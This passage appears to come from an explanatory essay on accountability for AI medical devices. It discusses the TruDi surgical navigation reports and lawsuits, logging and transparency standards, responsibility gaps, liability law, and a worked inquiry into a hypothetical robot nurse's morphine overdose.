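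### The TruDi reports

Regulators also depend on reports of problems after a device goes on sale, and these often don't show what went wrong. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi's software. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon chooses.

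Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, compares the unconfirmed reports that the FDA received before and after the change to TruDi. In the device's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

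Both stroke patients sued in Texas. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) dates Erin Ralph's operation to 23 June 2022, and Donna Fernihough's followed in May 2023. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it.

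Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. Both suits were continuing in February 2026. That month, Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's case to resolve their own dispute about sharing evidence.

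Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but they don't show how often surgeons used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity may also have made hospitals more likely to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

Even a real increase would not prove that AI caused it. Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system at the same time, and any navigation system can show an instrument in the wrong place if the patient's head moves relative to the tracking equipment. Both strokes also involved the same surgeon, whose technique could explain them.

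Integra is right that a report shows only that TruDi was in use during an operation that went wrong. But even if the AI was at fault, such reports could hardly have provided convincing evidence of it. Investigators would need to know where the system showed the instrument, where the instrument actually was, and which software was running. They could then run the older software on the same data and see whether it made the same mistake.

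If Acclarent did set an 80% target, choosing that number was a value judgment, because a higher target would have delayed a potentially useful feature and a lower one would have exposed patients to more errors. Calling a path "valid" may involve a similar judgment. A path that passes close to an artery may be shorter than a safer one, so somebody has to decide how much clearance a valid path needs.

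US monitoring of AI medical devices may soon improve. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how they perform in hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results. The FDA would benefit from the help, since Tuoi Tre News reports that one of its main units for assessing AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025. But performance data alone would not explain why a robot left a particular patient in pain.

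### What a log must hold

Alan Winfield, who built the robot that hesitated between two people in danger, proposed an "ethical black box" with Marina Jirotka in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what a robot senses and does, along with relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out why an accident happened.

To reconstruct a moral decision, they would need to know what the robot could have done as well as what it did. A log for the morphine case might contain the following entries.

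| What the log holds | Example | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their source and age | Pain 9 out of 10; breathing 11 a minute, measured two minutes ago | Whether the robot acted on old or false information |
| Options considered | Give 2 mg, wait, call again | Whether the robot overlooked a better option, such as calling a second doctor |
| Rule applied | Version 3 of the doctor's standing order | Whose decision the robot was carrying out |
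| Estimate and threshold | Estimated risk 0.8%, limit 1% | Whether a slightly different limit would have changed the decision |
| Chances to defer | Calls to the doctor and the nurse, neither answered | Whether a person could have decided instead |

The robot's log must record decisions to wait as well as decisions to act. If it recorded only actions, a patient's three hours in agony would appear as a gap between two routine checks. The log should also record what a supervisor saw and for how long. Without that record, a nurse who had ten seconds to approve a dose could more easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

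A rule-based robot can record the actual reasons for its decisions, but a robot run by a large neural network generally can't. If investigators ask a language model why it gave a dose, its answer may be plausible but wrong. They would learn more by rerunning the decision, which requires the exact inputs, the model version and any random numbers that affected the result. They could then apply the consistency tests, such as changing only the patient's race to see whether the dose changes.

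IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, describes how transparent an autonomous system should be to users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and an assessor can test whether a system reaches a given level.

For users, level 3 means the robot can explain what it has just done when asked. At level 4 it can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation. This would be especially useful in the morphine case, where a patient could ask in the afternoon what the robot would do if the doctor didn't answer at night, and object before the pain became severe.

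IEEE 7001 does not specify which level of transparency a hospital's robot needs. Transparency also does not make a decision right, since a robot could clearly explain a bad rule. Detailed logs threaten patients' privacy, because a bedside robot may record conversations with relatives. A hospital could delete sound and video after a few days unless something has gone wrong, but keep the decision entries for years. It should store those entries where neither its staff nor the manufacturer can alter them after an accident.

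### The responsibility gap

Even with a complete log, investigators may find nobody to blame. We usually blame people for harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Suppose a robot nurse run by a neural network gives far too much morphine in a situation nobody had foreseen. The engineers never chose that dose, the night nurse had no chance to stop it, and the robot is not a full moral agent.

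Many apparent gaps in responsibility disappear when we look at earlier decisions. If the robot followed a fixed 1% limit, somebody chose that limit. If nobody could predict what the robot would do, somebody still decided to use it on a patient, which may have been reckless. But if the manufacturer and hospital tested the robot thoroughly and had good evidence that it would harm fewer patients than nurses do, the overdose might be an accident that is nobody's fault, like a rare reaction to a good drug.

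This reply doesn't work for every case. Suppose the network has learned to give less morphine to patients with a certain accent, and the testers had no reason to suspect it. A nurse who did this would be acting wrongly. When the network does it, nobody has acted wrongly, but the patients have still suffered an injustice.

One response, from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), is to separate blame from the responsibility to explain a decision to the people it affects, answer to the public, and prevent future harm. The hospital could do all three for the patients with the accent even if nobody was to blame. Maximilian Kiener has similarly argued that people can voluntarily take responsibility for harm that an AI system caused. This would give the patients someone to hold to account without making that person guilty.

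John Danaher (2022) thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option has a serious moral cost, the person who chooses may carry the guilt for years, and letting a machine choose could spare them that. A night nurse who dreaded both giving and refusing the extra dose might well agree. But somebody would still have decided to hand the choice to a machine, and the patient's family could reasonably ask that person to justify it.

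The public also disagrees about who is responsible. In the iRobotSurgeon survey, Jamjoom and colleagues asked people to read five stories about surgery that harmed a patient and choose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible in each. They received 10,955 answers, and most people chose the manufacturer when the robot misplaced a screw.

Respondents were much more divided about the robot that had invented its own technique for pancreatic cancer. Slightly more chose the manufacturer than the surgeon, and 29.9% chose the hospital or another party. If respondents had been equally likely to choose the manufacturer or the surgeon, a gap at least this large between the two would occur by chance about one time in 15. Respondents said only who was most responsible, so the results don't show how many thought that several parties shared the responsibility.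 The results do suggest that a hospital should agree on who will answer for a robot before the robot harms anyone.

### How courts might treat a defensible choice

Courts can order compensation without settling whether there is a responsibility gap. Two robots might both work as their designers intended while treating patients with the same 0.8% risk of dangerous breathing depression from a modest extra dose. The robot with a 2% risk limit gives the dose, and its patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage. The robot with a 0.5% limit withholds it, and its patient spends the night in agony.

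In a negligence case, the patient has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In England, a doctor whose standing order allowed the dose would have a good defence if a responsible body of doctors supported the order and their reasons withstood scrutiny. The hospital could still be negligent if it had too few staff to respond to an alarm. A manufacturer that had compared several limits and consulted clinicians and patients would be in a stronger position than one that chose 2% because it was a round number, even if their robots behaved the same way.

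The hospital might also be liable for keeping the rule secret. Since English law entitles patients to know about the significant risks of their treatment, a patient could argue that someone should have explained the robot's limit and offered an alternative. This argument could succeed even if the limit was reasonable.

Product liability focuses on the robot rather than anyone's conduct. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, explain that US courts long treated software as a service but have begun to treat some of it as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother blamed the design of an AI chatbot for her son's death, a federal court in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A morphine limit looks much more like part of a design than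 an idea, and it is part of a physical machine.

Suing the makers of surgical systems remains difficult. *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed some of an injured man's claims against the maker of a robotic guidance system, but did not reject the rest merely because the man had failed to cite the right state law.

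In many US states, a patient who claims a design is defective must describe a reasonable, safer alternative. The patient with brain damage could propose the 0.5% limit, and the patient left in agony could propose the 2% limit. If courts accepted both arguments, neither robot would be acceptable. A robot that let a doctor adjust the limit for each patient might be better than both, but the doctor would then share the responsibility.

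Many US patients could not bring this kind of claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that have gone through premarket approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements. Autonomy may move a robot into this approval process. The FDA's approval of a 2% limit could then be the last official judgement on that limit, even if nobody at the agency considered why people disagree about it.

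New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and that people can sue the maker of a component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product. A patient might therefore sue both the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied its language model. The patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

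Under these rules, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test works well for settled cases, such as the expectation that a robot nurse will not give morphine to a patient who has almost stopped breathing. It is much less clear whether people are entitled to expect a limit of 0.5% instead of 2%. The answer may depend on what the manufacturer promised. A court could accept a 2% limit that the manual explained, but reject the same limit if the manual said the robot would never endanger a patient's breathing.

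The new rules give manufacturers a strong reason to keep good logs. If a manufacturer doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it without excessive difficulty.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This might protect the maker of the robot that gave less morphine to people with a certain accent, if no known test would have revealed the bias. Faegre Drinker notes that EU countries can choose not to allow this defence. A country that rejected it would make manufacturers pay for some harms in the responsibility gap.

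Liability may also encourage manufacturers to leave patients in pain. The EU rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but a night of severe pain with no lasting effects may not qualify. A company that expects to pay for brain damage but not for pain can save money by lowering the risk limit, even if patients would prefer a higher one.

People sometimes win compensation for untreated pain. In 2001 a California jury awarded $1.5 million to the family of William Bergman, an 85-year-old with cancer whose doctor had not treated his pain properly. The judge reduced the award to $250,000. The family sued under an elder abuse law, partly because California did not then let relatives recover damages for a dead person's pain in an ordinary negligence case.

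### An inquiry into the morphine case

A lawsuit may establish who has to pay without showing a hospital what to change. For that, the hospital could hold its own inquiry and look for four kinds of fault:

- **Standard:** the hospital adopted a rule that no serious moral view supports.
- **Specification:** the written instructions did not express the rule correctly.
- **Software:** the robot did not follow the written instructions.
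- **Supervision:** the people who were supposed to step in did not or could not.

Here is an invented example. The hospital's standard allows one extra 2 mg dose if the patient is in severe pain and breathing normally, and nobody has responded for 20 minutes. The specification defines normal breathing as at least ten breaths a minute at the latest reading. One night, the log shows the following:

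| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | Patient rates pain at 9 out of 10 and asks for morphine; breathing 15 a minute |
| 02:11 | Robot calls the doctor; no answer |
| 02:15 | Robot calls the nurse; no answer |
| 02:30 | Breathing 11 a minute |
| 02:32 | Options: give 2 mg, wait, call again. Conditions of the standing order met; robot gives 2 mg |
| 02:50 | Breathing 5 a minute; alarm sounds |
| 03:04 | Nurse arrives and gives a drug that reverses the morphine |

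The patient survives with brain damage. The investigators start with the software, because they can test it most directly. They run the same version of the program on the recorded inputs, and it gives the dose again. The specification also permits the dose, since 11 is more than 10. In case correct software acted on a false number, they compare the readings with those from a separate monitor. The readings match, and the investigators find no software fault.

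Next they ask the people who wrote the standard whether this patient was "breathing normally". The writers say no, because the patient's breathing had slowed by more than a quarter in 20 minutes, which would have worried any experienced nurse. The specification was at fault because it used only the latest reading. A correct proof that the software followed the specification would not have revealed this problem. The fault also contributed to the harm, since a specification that took the slowing into account would have stopped the robot from giving the dose.

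A bad outcome doesn't show that the standard was wrong, because any rule that accepts some risk will eventually harm someone. If the true risk of each extra dose is 0.8%, a hospital that gives 500 of them should expect about four serious cases even if nobody makes a mistake. If there were twelve, investigators would suspect that the robot was underestimating the risk, because chance would produce that many less than once in 1,000 times.

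They therefore judge the standard by what the hospital knew when it adopted it. A panel of clinicians and patients had considered the danger to breathing and the harm of leaving someone in pain. Some serious moral views support the panel's rule and others reject it, so the standard is contested but not at fault. However, the panel had assumed that a nurse would reach the patient within five minutes of an alarm.

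The nurse took 14 minutes to respond to the alarm. She was responsible for 12 robots and was resuscitating another patient when it sounded. The doctor was in surgery, and nobody was covering the doctor's calls. The investigators attribute the fault in supervision to the managers who planned the night shift, not to the nurse.

| Possible fault | Finding | Who should answer | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
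| Standard | Contested, but defensible | The panel that adopted it | Explain the rule to patients and let them refuse it in advance |
| Specification | Ignored the fall in breathing rate | The people who wrote and approved it | Add a rule about falling rates, then repeat the proofs and tests |
| Software | None found | Nobody | Nothing |
| Supervision | No nurse or doctor could respond in time | The managers who planned the shift | Provide cover, and suspend the standing order when there is none |

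The investigators might find no fault if the facts were slightly different. If the patient's breathing had stayed at 15 breaths a minute until the dose and the nurse had arrived within two minutes of the alarm, this could have been one of the four cases of harm the hospital should expect in 500 doses. The hospital would still owe the family an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it would have no good reason to punish anyone.

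The hospital should hold the same inquiry when the robot withholds morphine and a patient spends three hours in severe pain. An inquiry is less likely in this case, because no alarm sounds and the patient may be no worse by morning. The hospital could start one automatically whenever severe pain goes untreated for more than an hour. Otherwise it will mostly find faults that lead to too much morphine, and each revision of the rules will leave more patients in pain.
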